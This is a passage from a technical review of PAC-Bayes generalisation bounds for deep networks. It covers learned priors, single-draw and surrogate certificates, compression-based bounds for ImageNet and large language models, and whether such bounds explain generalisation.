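Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that a certificate of 1.5% from 60,000 examples requires the prior to assign a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to networks with a training error below 1.65%. They argue that this is a demanding condition for a prior that has not seen any data. To illustrate, they imagine a prior that sorts the MNIST images perfectly into 20 clusters, two for each digit, and then labels the clusters at random. About one draw in 10²⁰ gets every label right, which is far below the required probability.

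These numbers depend heavily on Catoni's bound, which is loose when training errors are rare. Maurer's version gives a certificate of 1.5% if the prior puts a probability of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on networks without training errors. The random labelling of 20 clusters would easily meet this condition, and its certificate would be about 0.09%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less of the prior, but the difference is so large that their figures are of little use for judging the bounds used in practice.

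Their theorem still applies to the tighter bounds. It implies that a prior gives the same best certificate for correctly labelled and randomly labelled data if its training errors are distributed the same way on both. To give a better certificate for the real labels, the prior must favour functions that fit them. A learned prior does so because it was trained on the first part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues therefore argue that such bounds detect good generalisation without explaining it.

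### Do these bounds explain what a test only reports?

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* anticipates this objection. It argues that a held-out bound certifies that a network generalises but does not explain why, and that it covers only a network trained without the held-out data. A PAC-Bayes certificate covers a posterior trained on all the data, and its KL term measures how far the evaluation examples moved that posterior from the prior. A small KL term would mean that training is stable, in that earlier examples largely determine the final weights.

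A posterior that memorises random labels must have a large KL divergence from the prior, as in the 2017 experiment, so a small divergence is strong evidence against memorisation. For the posteriors centred on SGD weights, the MNIST certificate of 0.11 is evidence that the final weights do not depend on memorising the evaluation labels. Testing the network at the prior's centre would not provide this evidence about the final weights.

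However, the explanation covers only the last stage of learning. In the first stage, before the prior is fixed, the MNIST error falls from about 90% to 2%, and no term in the bound accounts for this drop. In the best MNIST results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the posterior has the same test error as the network at the prior's centre, so the last stage brings no improvement for the bound to explain.

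When the posterior learned more, its certificate was worse. With half of CIFAR-10 used for the prior, the 9-layer network at the prior's centre had a test error of 0.252. Training with the lambda objective reduced the error to 0.231 but gave a certificate of 0.373. Training with the classic objective left the error almost unchanged at 0.254 and gave a certificate of 0.290. The reply is right about what a PAC-Bayes bound can measure in principle, but the tightest certificates come from posteriors that learned almost nothing after the prior was fixed.

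### Small data sets and sequential priors

PAC-Bayes should be most useful when examples are too scarce to set any aside for a test. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* They used artificial classification problems with one-dimensional inputs, so that they could optimise both the prior and the form of the bound numerically. Their PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the held-out bound based on the binary KL divergence, but the sharpest held-out bounds, which use exact binomial probabilities, were still tighter.

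They also proved a lower limit on the average value of a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds. If the posterior equals the prior, this limit is the binary KL held-out bound. Better versions of the theorem could therefore remove the extra logarithmic term, but within this family they cannot beat the held-out bound on average unless the posterior improves on the prior.

Another possibility is to waste less of the data. With a single split, the examples used for the prior do not count towards the final budget, even though they contain information about how accurate the prior is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, avoid this loss by processing the data in several parts, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next. They write the true error of the second posterior as

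e(Q₂) = [e(Q₂) − γ e(Q₁)] + γ e(Q₁),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The last term needs a bound on the first posterior, which can use all the data because its own prior did not depend on any of them. The term in brackets needs a bound computed from the examples that Q₁ has not seen. If the two posteriors make mostly the same mistakes, this difference varies little from one example to the next, so relatively few examples are enough to bound it tightly. The same step can be repeated for a third posterior and beyond. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, Wu, Zhang and colleagues report considerably tighter bounds than a single split gives.

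## Does a bound on the random network say anything about the ordinary one?

A PAC-Bayes certificate covers a network that draws new weights for every prediction, but practitioners usually want a guarantee for one fixed set of weights. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) calls this a limitation of classical PAC-Bayes bounds. The 2017 certificate of 0.161 does not apply to the 600-unit network that SGD returned, even though that network had a lower test error than the stochastic one (1.8% against 3.4%). Dziugaite and Roy left the error of the network at the posterior mean as an open problem, and thought a return to deterministic networks might "require additional structure".

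The certificate bounds the average true error of networks whose weights we draw once from the posterior and then keep. This average equals the true error of the stochastic network, so it is at most 0.161. A particular draw may be much worse. By Markov's inequality, we know only that at most about 32% of the draws have a true error of 0.5 or more.

### Why the mean can be worse than the average

Suppose the correct answer is always +1, and a network with one weight w gives every input the score |w| − 0.1. Let the posterior for w be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The stochastic network is wrong only when w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens in 8% of draws. The network at the mean has w = 0, so it gives every input a score of −0.1 and is always wrong.

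In this example, the training error of the mean network would reveal the problem, but not if networks with w near 0 were wrong only on images outside the training set.

With many weights, the average error over the posterior contains almost no information about the error at its mean, because nearly every draw lies far from the mean. For the 600-unit network, which has 471,601 weights, that distance is about 687 posterior standard deviations.

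*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) identifies the exact penalty that a bound for the mean network has to add. Jensen's inequality would guarantee that the loss at the mean is no higher than the average loss if the loss were a convex function of the weights, but it is not convex for typical neural networks. The penalty is the loss at the mean minus the average loss on new data, minus the same difference on the training data. For smooth losses, the paper bounds this penalty using measures of how flat the loss is around the mean, and the bound shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The result does not apply directly to the count of errors, which is not smooth.

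### The majority vote and the factor of two

A certificate for the stochastic network also bounds the error of one deterministic classifier, the majority vote. For each input, it predicts the label that the largest share of the posterior's networks would predict.

Let r be the probability that a network drawn from Q misclassifies a particular example. If the vote is wrong, some wrong answer has at least as much support as the correct one, so the correct answer has at most half of the total and r is at least ½. The error of the vote on this example, which is 0 or 1, is therefore at most 2r. Averaging over examples gives

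> true error of the majority vote ≤ 2 × e(Q).

Doubling the 2017 bounds for the six networks trained on true labels gives majority-vote bounds of 0.32 to 0.45, which are still better than guessing. The factor of two is needed when slightly more than half of the networks fail on the same inputs. If their mistakes fall on different inputs, the majority vote can have a much lower error than the individual networks. For example, if three equally likely classifiers each err on a separate 10% of the inputs, their majority vote is always correct.

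For a linear classifier with Gaussian weights, the score of any input is distributed symmetrically around the mean classifier's score, so the vote matches the mean classifier's prediction. Deep networks lack this symmetry, so the vote generally differs from both the mean network and the SGD network. Computing the vote also requires evaluating many networks for every prediction.

### Where do the SGD weights lie in the posterior?

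Dziugaite and Roy also tested how far their search had moved from the SGD solution. They drew 10,000 networks from the posterior and counted how many lay closer to the posterior mean than the SGD weights did, measuring distance in units of each weight's posterior standard deviation. With true labels, the count was zero for every architecture. With random labels, the search had moved the mean far from the SGD weights.

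The true-label result supports the view that the region of low average error surrounds the SGD solution. But the test is easy to pass, because all the draws lie so far from the mean. The SGD weights of the 600-unit network would pass even if each were 0.99 standard deviations from its mean.

The bound does not certify the SGD network's error, even though that network's weights lie inside the posterior. Any single setting of the weights has probability zero under a Gaussian, so the stochastic network's error would be the same even if the network at that setting were useless. We know the SGD network is accurate because Dziugaite and Roy measured its test error.

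### Noise resilience and margins

A guarantee for the fixed network becomes possible if noise in the weights cannot change its answers. The *margin* on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, choose Gaussian noise so small that, with probability at least ½, it changes every score on every possible input by less than γ/4. They keep only the draws that satisfy this condition, which at most roughly doubles the KL divergence. The noise can then change any margin by less than γ/2, and the proof has three steps:

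1. If the fixed network misclassifies a new image, its margin is at most 0, so every noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on that image.
2. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds how often the noisy networks have margins below γ/2 on new images, using how often this happens on the training images.
3. If a noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on a training image, the fixed network has a margin below γ there.

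The true error of the fixed network is therefore at most the fraction of training images with a margin below γ, plus a term that depends on the KL divergence:

4√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1)).

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes this chain of inequalities as a standard way to make PAC-Bayes bounds deterministic.

The first condition is very strict because it must hold for every possible input. Neyshabur and colleagues guarantee it using the *spectral norm* of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The permitted noise shrinks as the product of these norms grows, as it would have to if every layer stretched its input as much as possible.

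The resulting bound can be very large. For a network with one hidden layer, inputs of 784 pixels and length 10, a spectral norm of 2 in each layer and a margin of 10, the proof allows noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.00007. If the weights have the same total length as the starting weights of the 2017 network, about 24, the KL divergence from a prior centred at zero is about 56 billion nats. With 55,000 images, the KL term adds about 4,000 to the error bound. Neyshabur and colleagues derive a formula that relates error to norms and margins. They report no certificate below 1 and acknowledge that the numerical bounds of Dziugaite and Roy are much tighter.

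Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, replace this worst case with properties that can be measured on the training images. For example, a ReLU unit is stable under small noise if its input is far from zero, because the noise cannot switch it on or off. They treat the failure of such a condition as a kind of error and use PAC-Bayes to bound how often it occurs on new images, since assuming that the condition holds there would be circular. They proceed layer by layer, because stable lower layers keep the properties of the next layer stable.

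This gives a bound for the original network without the product of spectral norms. In practice these norms are about 2 or 3, so their product at least doubles with each extra layer. However, the new bound grows as the ReLU input closest to zero on the training set approaches zero. A layer of 600 units has 33 million inputs on 55,000 images. If these were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the one closest to zero would have a magnitude of about 0.00000003. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore expect their bound to be large in practice. They attribute this to the conditions they chose, and hope that better ones will give smaller bounds within the same framework.

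### Bounds for a single draw

It is much cheaper to certify one network drawn at random from the posterior. Researchers call such results *disintegrated* PAC-Bayes bounds. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, credit a general version to Rivasplata and colleagues. The proof needs only a small change to that of the ordinary theorem. As before, let g(w) be m times the binary KL divergence between the training error and the true error. For a given sample, the average over Q of

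exp(g(w)) × P(w)/Q(w)

is at most the average of exp(g) under P, because Q(w) cancels. The average of that quantity over samples is at most 2√m. Applying Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw together shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

> kl(ê(w) ‖ e(w)) ≤ [ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m.

The bound now uses the errors of a single network, and that network's log-ratio replaces the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence. However, the bound no longer holds for all posteriors at once. The algorithm that produces the posterior must be fixed in advance, and the guarantee covers only one draw. Anyone who draws 100 networks and keeps the best has to adjust the bound for that selection.

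This makes the bound only slightly looser. If the prior and posterior have the same variance, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of √(2 KL(Q‖P)), which is about 101 nats for a divergence of 5,144. If one network drawn from such a posterior had a training error of 0.028 and a log-ratio two standard deviations above average, its certificate would be about 0.165, compared with 0.161 for the stochastic network. The drawn network would probably have a test error near 3.4%, because it would contain the same noise.

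The sampled log-ratio is harder to use as a training objective because its gradient contains noise with a standard deviation of 1/σ for each weight, where σ is the posterior's standard deviation. Small values of σ therefore make training unstable. Viallard and colleagues replace the log-ratio with a *Rényi divergence*, which does not depend on the draw. For Gaussians with equal variances, the version they use is exactly twice the KL divergence. This doubling would raise the certificate in the example to about 0.25, but it has little effect when a learned prior keeps the divergence to a few nats.

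Their experiments used learned priors and show both sides of this trade-off. With the larger of two learning rates and σ² = 0.00001, the sampled log-ratio gave a certificate of 0.69 on the hardest of three data sets, while the Rényi version gave 0.30. With the smaller learning rate, the sampled version also worked well. On MNIST, it certified an error of about 1.3% for single networks, with a test error of 0.8%. As with other learned priors, such a low number is due largely to the network at the prior's centre.

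Ordinary training already starts from randomly drawn weights. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022) uses this randomness to derive disintegrated bounds for networks trained by gradient descent. These bounds hold with high probability over the training set and the initialisation, so they don't require adding noise to the trained weights.

### Partly averaged networks

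Another approach is to compute part of the average over weights exactly. Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *Differentiable PAC–Bayes Objectives with Partially Aggregated Neural Networks*, do this for the last layer of a two-class network whose output is the sign of w·a, where a lists the activations of the last hidden layer. If w is Gaussian with mean μ and a variance of 1 for each weight, the average output is

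erf(μ·a / (√2 ‖a‖)),

where erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. If μ·a/‖a‖ is 1, for example, the average is 0.68, so 84% of the draws answer +1. As in the method of Clerico and colleagues, training can then reduce the classification error directly. The earlier layers remain random, and training still has to sample them.

Biggs and Guedj used the two-class MNIST task of 2017, with three hidden layers of 100 units and a prior centred on the random starting weights. Their best certificate was 15.5%, for a network with a test error of 6.5%. An ordinary network of the same shape had a test error of 1.8%.

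The 15.5% still applies to a classifier that draws new weights for each prediction. Using the sign of the average output instead would give a majority vote, and its certificate would double to 31%. The comparison method, from *Dichotomize and Generalize* (Letarte, Germain and colleagues, 2019), does predict with the sign of an average, so its certificate includes the same factor of two. That certificate was 40.8%, although the method's test error was lower, at 5.3%. Partial averaging therefore makes training easier and gives a better certificate for the stochastic network, but does not remove the randomness.

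Averaging every layer exactly usually takes too much computation, because the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. A network with one hidden layer of erf units is an exception, because each unit computes the average output of a sign unit with Gaussian weights. Biggs and Guedj combined this idea with a margin argument in 2022. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024) calls the result the first non-vacuous bound for a learned network itself rather than a proxy. The bound requires the erf activation function, which few practitioners use.

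### Certifying a surrogate

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain leave the target network unchanged in *Bound to Disagree*. They certify a second network, the *surrogate*, and then measure how often the two disagree. If the target is wrong on an image, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two give different answers. Hence

> true error of the target ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

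Measuring how often the random network and the target network disagree requires no labels. Each image is an independent trial in which they either agree or disagree, so a held-out bound applies to the disagreement rate, provided that neither network was trained on the images. The method works for any target network, because the target's size and weights do not appear in the bound.

The surrogate can be a stochastic network with a PAC-Bayes certificate, or a network compressed to a description short enough for a finite-class bound to apply. The targets were a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR10. All numbers are percentages, and the certificates use learned priors or pretrained surrogates.

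| Surrogate and data | Surrogate test error | Surrogate certificate | Target test error | Target certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, MNIST | 0.82 | 2.28 | 0.50 | 4.83 |
| Compressed, MNIST | 0.89 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 3.45 |
| PAC-Bayes, CIFAR10 | 11.33 | 14.04 | 5.84 | 28.13 |
| Compressed, CIFAR10 | 14.95 | 20.15 | 5.84 | 35.06 |

The lowest certificates for the target, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR10, came from a simpler surrogate, an ordinary network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Its own certificate was in effect a held-out bound. On MNIST, the PAC-Bayes surrogate had a lower certificate of its own but gave a higher one for the target, because its random weights made it disagree with the target more often.

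The method penalises a target for being better than its surrogate, because an image that the target gets right and the surrogate gets wrong counts both as a surrogate error and as a disagreement. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates. On CIFAR10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate had an error rate of 11.3% and the target had a test error of 5.8%, so the bound could not fall much below 11.3% + 5.5% = 16.8%, even with unlimited data.

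Labels would make the problem much easier. The CIFAR10 experiment used about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If the target had the same error rate on these images as on the test set, a held-out bound using their labels would be about 6.4%. The surrogate method is therefore useful mainly when new images are easy to collect but hard to label.

We can use the same inequality to estimate the bound that the 2017 certificate would imply for the network that SGD returned. With two classes, two networks disagree on an image exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The SGD network had a test error of 1.8% and the stochastic network 3.4%, so they disagree on between 1.6% and 5.2% of the test images. If we measured the disagreement on those 10,000 images, without using their labels, and allowed a further failure probability of 0.025, the SGD network would have a certificate between 0.18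 and 0.22.

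## Do non-vacuous bounds reach larger images and language models?

Researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet and for language models with up to 70 billion weights. Most of these bounds apply to a compressed version of the network rather than the network as trained. The Gaussian method of 2017 did not give non-vacuous bounds at this scale with a data-free prior, which is a prior chosen without using any of the training data. The later results use a different prior, which favours networks with short descriptions.

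### Why the Gaussian method stalls

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, ran the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with data-free priors on MNIST and harder image datasets. The certified upper bound on error rose from 21.7% on MNIST to 46.5% on Fashion-MNIST, 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CIFAR-100. The lower CIFAR-10 certificates of García-Pérez and colleagues came from small networks that still misclassified more than half of the training images.

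The main obstacle is that the KL divergence grows on harder data, because a network needs more precise weights to separate similar classes. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%. Under the 2017 starting prior, with a standard deviation of 0.05, even this much noise gives a KL divergence of 1.1 nats per weight, or over 12 million nats for 11 million weights. For the bound to beat guessing with 50,000 images and ten classes, the total must stay below about 115,000 nats, roughly a hundredth of that. Learning a separate variance for each weight would reduce the total, and so would a narrower prior, though a narrower prior increases the penalty for moving the means.

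Noisy gradients make the search harder. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along one weight, whose noise has variance 0.0001, and a slope of 0.1 from everything else. The average gradient for the logarithm of that weight's standard deviation is 0.0001, but an estimate from a single draw of noise has a standard deviation of about 0.001. Reducing that standard deviation to the size of the average gradient takes about 100 draws. Pitas got better bounds by using a formula for the variances, which suggests that this noise matters in practice.

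Training both a mean and a variance for every weight also takes more memory and computation. This does not directly loosen the bound, and there is little evidence that it is a serious barrier, since the CIFAR-10 certificates of García-Pérez and colleagues barely worsened when the networks had far more weights.

### Turning a file size into a KL divergence

The alternative is to choose, before seeing the data, a code that turns each network into a string of bits. The prior gives a network with a file of ℓ bits a probability proportional to m(ℓ) × 2^(−ℓ), where m is any probability distribution over file lengths. There are at most 2^ℓ different files of length ℓ, so these values add up to at most 1. For a posterior concentrated on a single network, the divergence is therefore

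> KL(Q‖P) ≤ ℓ ln 2 − ln m(ℓ).

The last term is small, adding 50 nats if m is uniform over all lengths up to 2^72 bits. Unlike a Gaussian, this prior gives a single network a finite divergence, so the certificate can cover a network with fixed weights, provided those are the weights stored in the file.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used this idea to obtain the first non-vacuous certificate for ImageNet. They removed 67% of the weights from a MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones. They then rounded the remaining weights to a short list of values, which reduced the file from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB.

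They also added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights. If many neighbouring files describe equally good networks, the bound can leave out the bits used to choose among them, by the same reasoning as Hinton and van Camp's bits-back code. This reduced the effective size by 102 KiB, to 350 KiB, but made the network stochastic again.

The certificate follows from the effective size:

- 350 KiB is 350 × 1,024 × 8 = 2,867,200 bits.
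- Multiplying by ln 2 gives about 1,987,000 nats.
- Dividing by 1.28 million training images gives a budget of 1.55 nats per image.

The network misclassified 35% of the training images, and kl⁻¹(0.35 | 1.55) is 0.965. This matches the published certificate of 96.5%, although Zhou and colleagues used Catoni's form of the bound. Pinsker's relaxation would have given 1.23. The certificate is only slightly below the 99.9% error rate of random guessing and far above the pruned network's validation error of about 40%. When the network was allowed five guesses per image, the certificate was 89%.

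The same compression method gave a bound of 46% on ten-digit MNIST, worse than the Gaussian certificates of about 30%. Zhou and colleagues estimated that an effective size of 30 KiB would give a sharp ImageNet bound if the network kept a training accuracy of 90%. That bound would be about 0.32 by the calculation above.

### Training inside a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues made the files much smaller by restricting the network during training. They wrote its D weights as

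θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the file needs to store only w.

They then rounded each entry of w to one of a few levels and trained the levels together with w. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient calculation uses a slope of 1 instead. Arithmetic coding then gives shorter codes to the more common levels. With 1,000 entries, seven levels and an average of 2 bits per entry, the entries take 2,000 bits, and the levels and their frequencies take about 180 more. The file also records any settings chosen after seeing the data, such as d, which adds 4 bits if it was chosen from 16 values.

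The table lists, in per cent, the certificates obtained with data-free priors. The earlier ImageNet result is the compression bound of Zhou and colleagues. The other results use Gaussian posteriors.

| Data set | Guessing | Earlier method | Random subspace | File size (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 1.2 |
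| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 46.3 |

(The paper's running text gives 94.1% for ImageNet.)

The MNIST file has about 3,100 bits, or 0.036 nats per image, compared with 0.104 for the convolutional network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with the quadratic objective. Most of the improvement comes from the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps, the MNIST file grew to 6.5 KB, and the certificate rose to 47.9% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

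The networks that compress to small files are less accurate. Maurer's bound, applied to the certificates and file sizes, implies that the compressed CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a third of its training images, and the ImageNet network nearly three quarters. The ImageNet file is about an eighth of the effective size that Zhou and colleagues reached, but the certificate improved by only three percentage points because the training error roughly doubled.

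Taking θ₀ from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 certificate to 35.1%. As with other learned priors, the bound accounts only for what the network learned after pretraining.

### Language models: bounds over documents

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) bounded a model's average loss on a new document. The loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged over the tokens in the document. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits.

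This loss has no upper limit, so they changed the model's predictions by mixing them with uniform guessing:

p(token) = (1 − α) × p_model(token) + α/V,

where V is the number of possible tokens. With α = 0.1, the loss can never exceed 18.9 bits, even when the model gives the correct token a probability of zero. The file records α, so they could choose it after training. The bound is then

> expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

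where h is the model, Δ is the width of the range of possible losses and m is the number of documents. Tokens within a document depend on one another, but the bound requires only that the documents be independent. They evaluated the training loss on a random sample of 10,000 documents, which adds a small correction.

To make the file small enough, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights from scratch, restricting each change to a weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices whose entries lay in a random subspace. The bound for this model was 12.12 bits, and at most 96.4% of its top predictions would be wrong. The bound for GPT-2 trained normally was 70.76 bits.

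The restrictions made the model much worse. Its loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the normal model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence for this is weak. Models with 354 to 849 million weights had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, with no steady trend, and their bounds on top-prediction errors hardly changed.

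### Counting tokens in place of documents

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counts tokens allows a much larger file. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved such a bound without assuming that tokens are independent. Given the text so far, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value has mean zero. The sum of these differences is a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality limits how large it can become. The result looks like the document bound, with m now the number of tokens.

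But the left-hand side is now the loss expected if we kept every context in the sample and redrew only its next token. The guarantee therefore does not cover new contexts, which are mostly what users give a language model.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow many different continuations, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by remembering the old ones. They also estimate this loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and find a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 comes in only four sizes, and larger models tend to do better on almost any measure.

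The token bound needs much less compression. The larger models were publicly available versions of LLaMA2 whose weights had been rounded to 2 bits each after training. They were evaluated on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Certified model | Guarantee covers | Bound (bits per token) | Guessing (bits) | Bound on top-prediction error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, subspace training | New documents | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4 |
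| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded | New tokens in old contexts | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | New tokens in old contexts | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights, 2 bits each | New tokens in old contexts | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | New tokens in old contexts | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3 |

The largest LLaMA2 model has the worst bound because of its file size. At 2 bits per weight, 7 billion weights come to 9.7 billion nats. Dividing this by 2 × 1.2 trillion and taking the square root gives a penalty of about 6 percentage points on the error rate. For 70 billion weights, the penalty is about 20 points, which outweighs the model's better predictions.

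The bounds are valid even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text LLaMA2 was trained on, because the theorem covers every model that the code can describe, wherever its weights came from. The bounds also reflect more than simple word statistics. The best bound for a model that predicts each token from counts of short token sequences was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2.

The LLaMA2 comparison keeps the amount of text fixed, but developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models that follow the Chinchilla scaling laws, which keep the number of weights per token constant to make the best use of computing power. They found that larger models lose less from rounding and so need fewer bits per weight, which reduces the file size per token. The loss also varies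 less from token to token in larger models. Their martingale inequality gives a tighter bound when this variation is smaller, whereas Azuma's depends only on the range of the loss. Both effects shrink the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss as models grow.

### Attempts to avoid the weights altogether

Two papers from late 2026 try to make the bound independent of the number of weights. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) places the prior on data distributions. A *Dirichlet process* generates random data distributions, and training a network on each one gives a prior over weights. Updating the process with the real training data gives the posterior. Processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence over weights is at most the divergence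 over data distributions, however large the network.

Vashishtha reports MNIST certificates of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks with up to 4.2 million weights, but the proof has a gap. Vashishtha divides the data space into cells and computes the divergence from the count of examples in each cell. Grouping data into cells cannot increase the divergence, so this gives a lower limit on the divergence over data distributions, while the proof requires an upper limit. With the experiment's uniform prior, the full divergence is infinite because the posterior puts probability on the exact training examples and the prior puts none there.

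Random labels show that this gap matters. The 256 cells in the MNIST experiment divide only the images, so the labels do not affect the penalty, which is 8.7 percentage points for all six networks tested. A network that memorised random labels would receive a certificate of about 9%, although its true error would be 90%. The reported numbers are therefore not valid certificates. Even with a correct proof, they would apply to networks retrained on randomly reweighted data rather than to the network as trained.

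Göring and colleagues do certify the network as trained, but with held-out bounds instead of PAC-Bayes. They divide the training data into five parts and train an extra network on each set of four. On the fifth part, they classify every image by a vote among the training images closest to it in the extra network's last hidden layer. The error of the original network is then at most the sum of three rates:

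1. how often the vote is wrong;
2. how often the vote and the extra network disagree;
3. how often the extra network and the original network disagree, measured on new images without labels.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the observed rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowing for sampling error brings the certificate to 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the certificate was 44.6% and the test error 19.4%. Göring and colleagues call this the first non-vacuous CIFAR-100 certificate they know of for an unmodified network trained from scratch. Lotfi and colleagues' 94.6% certificate was for a compressed network.

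The vote is useful for studying what the hidden layer has learned, but the certificate can be computed without it. Testing the extra network directly against the labels in the fifth part replaces the first two rates with a single rate that is never larger than their sum. If the extra network's error were 5%, the CIFAR-10 certificate would fall to about 8%.

Their ImageNet certificate of 23.1% applies instead to a nearest-neighbour vote based on the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network that they left unchanged. They tested the vote on about 10,000 labelled images that it had not used, so the result is an ordinary held-out bound for that classifier.

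## Does a non-vacuous bound explain why networks generalise?

People use certificates like the 0.161 of 2017 to support three different claims:

1. This particular stochastic network errs on at most 16.1% of new images.
2. The network has a property that makes networks generalise.
3. SGD tends to produce networks with this property.

The PAC-Bayes theorem establishes only the claim about the particular network. A bound computed from held-out data also establishes that claim, but it is not usually considered an explanation of why the network generalises. The claims about a general property and about SGD need further evidence.

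Dziugaite and Roy argued that an explanation of why networks generalise needs a nonvacuous bound as one of its steps. For example, showing that SGD tends to find networks with small weights doesn't imply that these networks generalise if the best error bound for them is above 1. They proposed that SGD solutions generalise because each is surrounded by a broad region of low training error close to the initial weights. Their bounds show that such regions exist for their MNIST networks, because a posterior can have both a low training error and a small KL divergence only if there is such a region.

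Dziugaite and Roy left open whether SGD necessarily produces this structure, and suspected that one condition might be a Bayes error rate near zero, which means that the image almost determines the label. They also said that they could not entirely explain how well the networks generalise. Their search ran for 200,000 steps after SGD had finished, so it shows that a good region lies near the SGD solution, but not that SGD tends to find such regions. A stronger test, which they did not run, would start the same search from networks that fit the true labels but generalise badly. If the resulting bounds were just as low, we would learn little about SGD from the region.

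### Network size and random labels

If the certificate measured what determines test error, networks with lower certificates should make fewer errors. The 2017 results show no sign of this. Between the 600-unit network and the largest one, the certificate rose from 0.161 to 0.223, while test error fell from 0.018 to 0.015 for the SGD networks and rose from 0.034 to 0.035 for the stochastic ones. Of the 15 pairs among the six networks, 13 differ in SGD test error, and in 10 of those the network with the higher certificate had the lower error. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, so the larger networks are not clearly better, but the certificate rises with size for a reason unrelated to their errors.

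Dziugaite and Roy suggest that network symmetries may be part of the reason. The logarithm of the number of ways to order the hidden units is about 14,600 for the largest network and 3,240 for the 600-unit network. The largest network's KL divergence is only 3,414 nats higher, so a bound that ignored the order of the units might not rise with size at all. However, a bound can ignore the order only if its prior treats all units alike, which the 2017 prior does not. Nobody has computed such a bound, so this remains a conjecture.

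The contrast between true and random labels doesn't favour broad regions over any other explanation. The same architecture had a KL divergence of 5,144 nats on true labels and 201,131 on random ones, but any valid bound on the error must be at least 0.5 when coin tosses decide the labels, whatever property it uses. The low divergence on true labels is the informative result, because it shows that a network can classify digits fairly well without moving far from its random start.

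### Flatness and rescaled weights

The idea that flat minima generalise is older than the 2017 bound. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that the weights at a flat minimum need less precision and therefore have a shorter description. Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches tended to end in sharper minima and gave worse test results.

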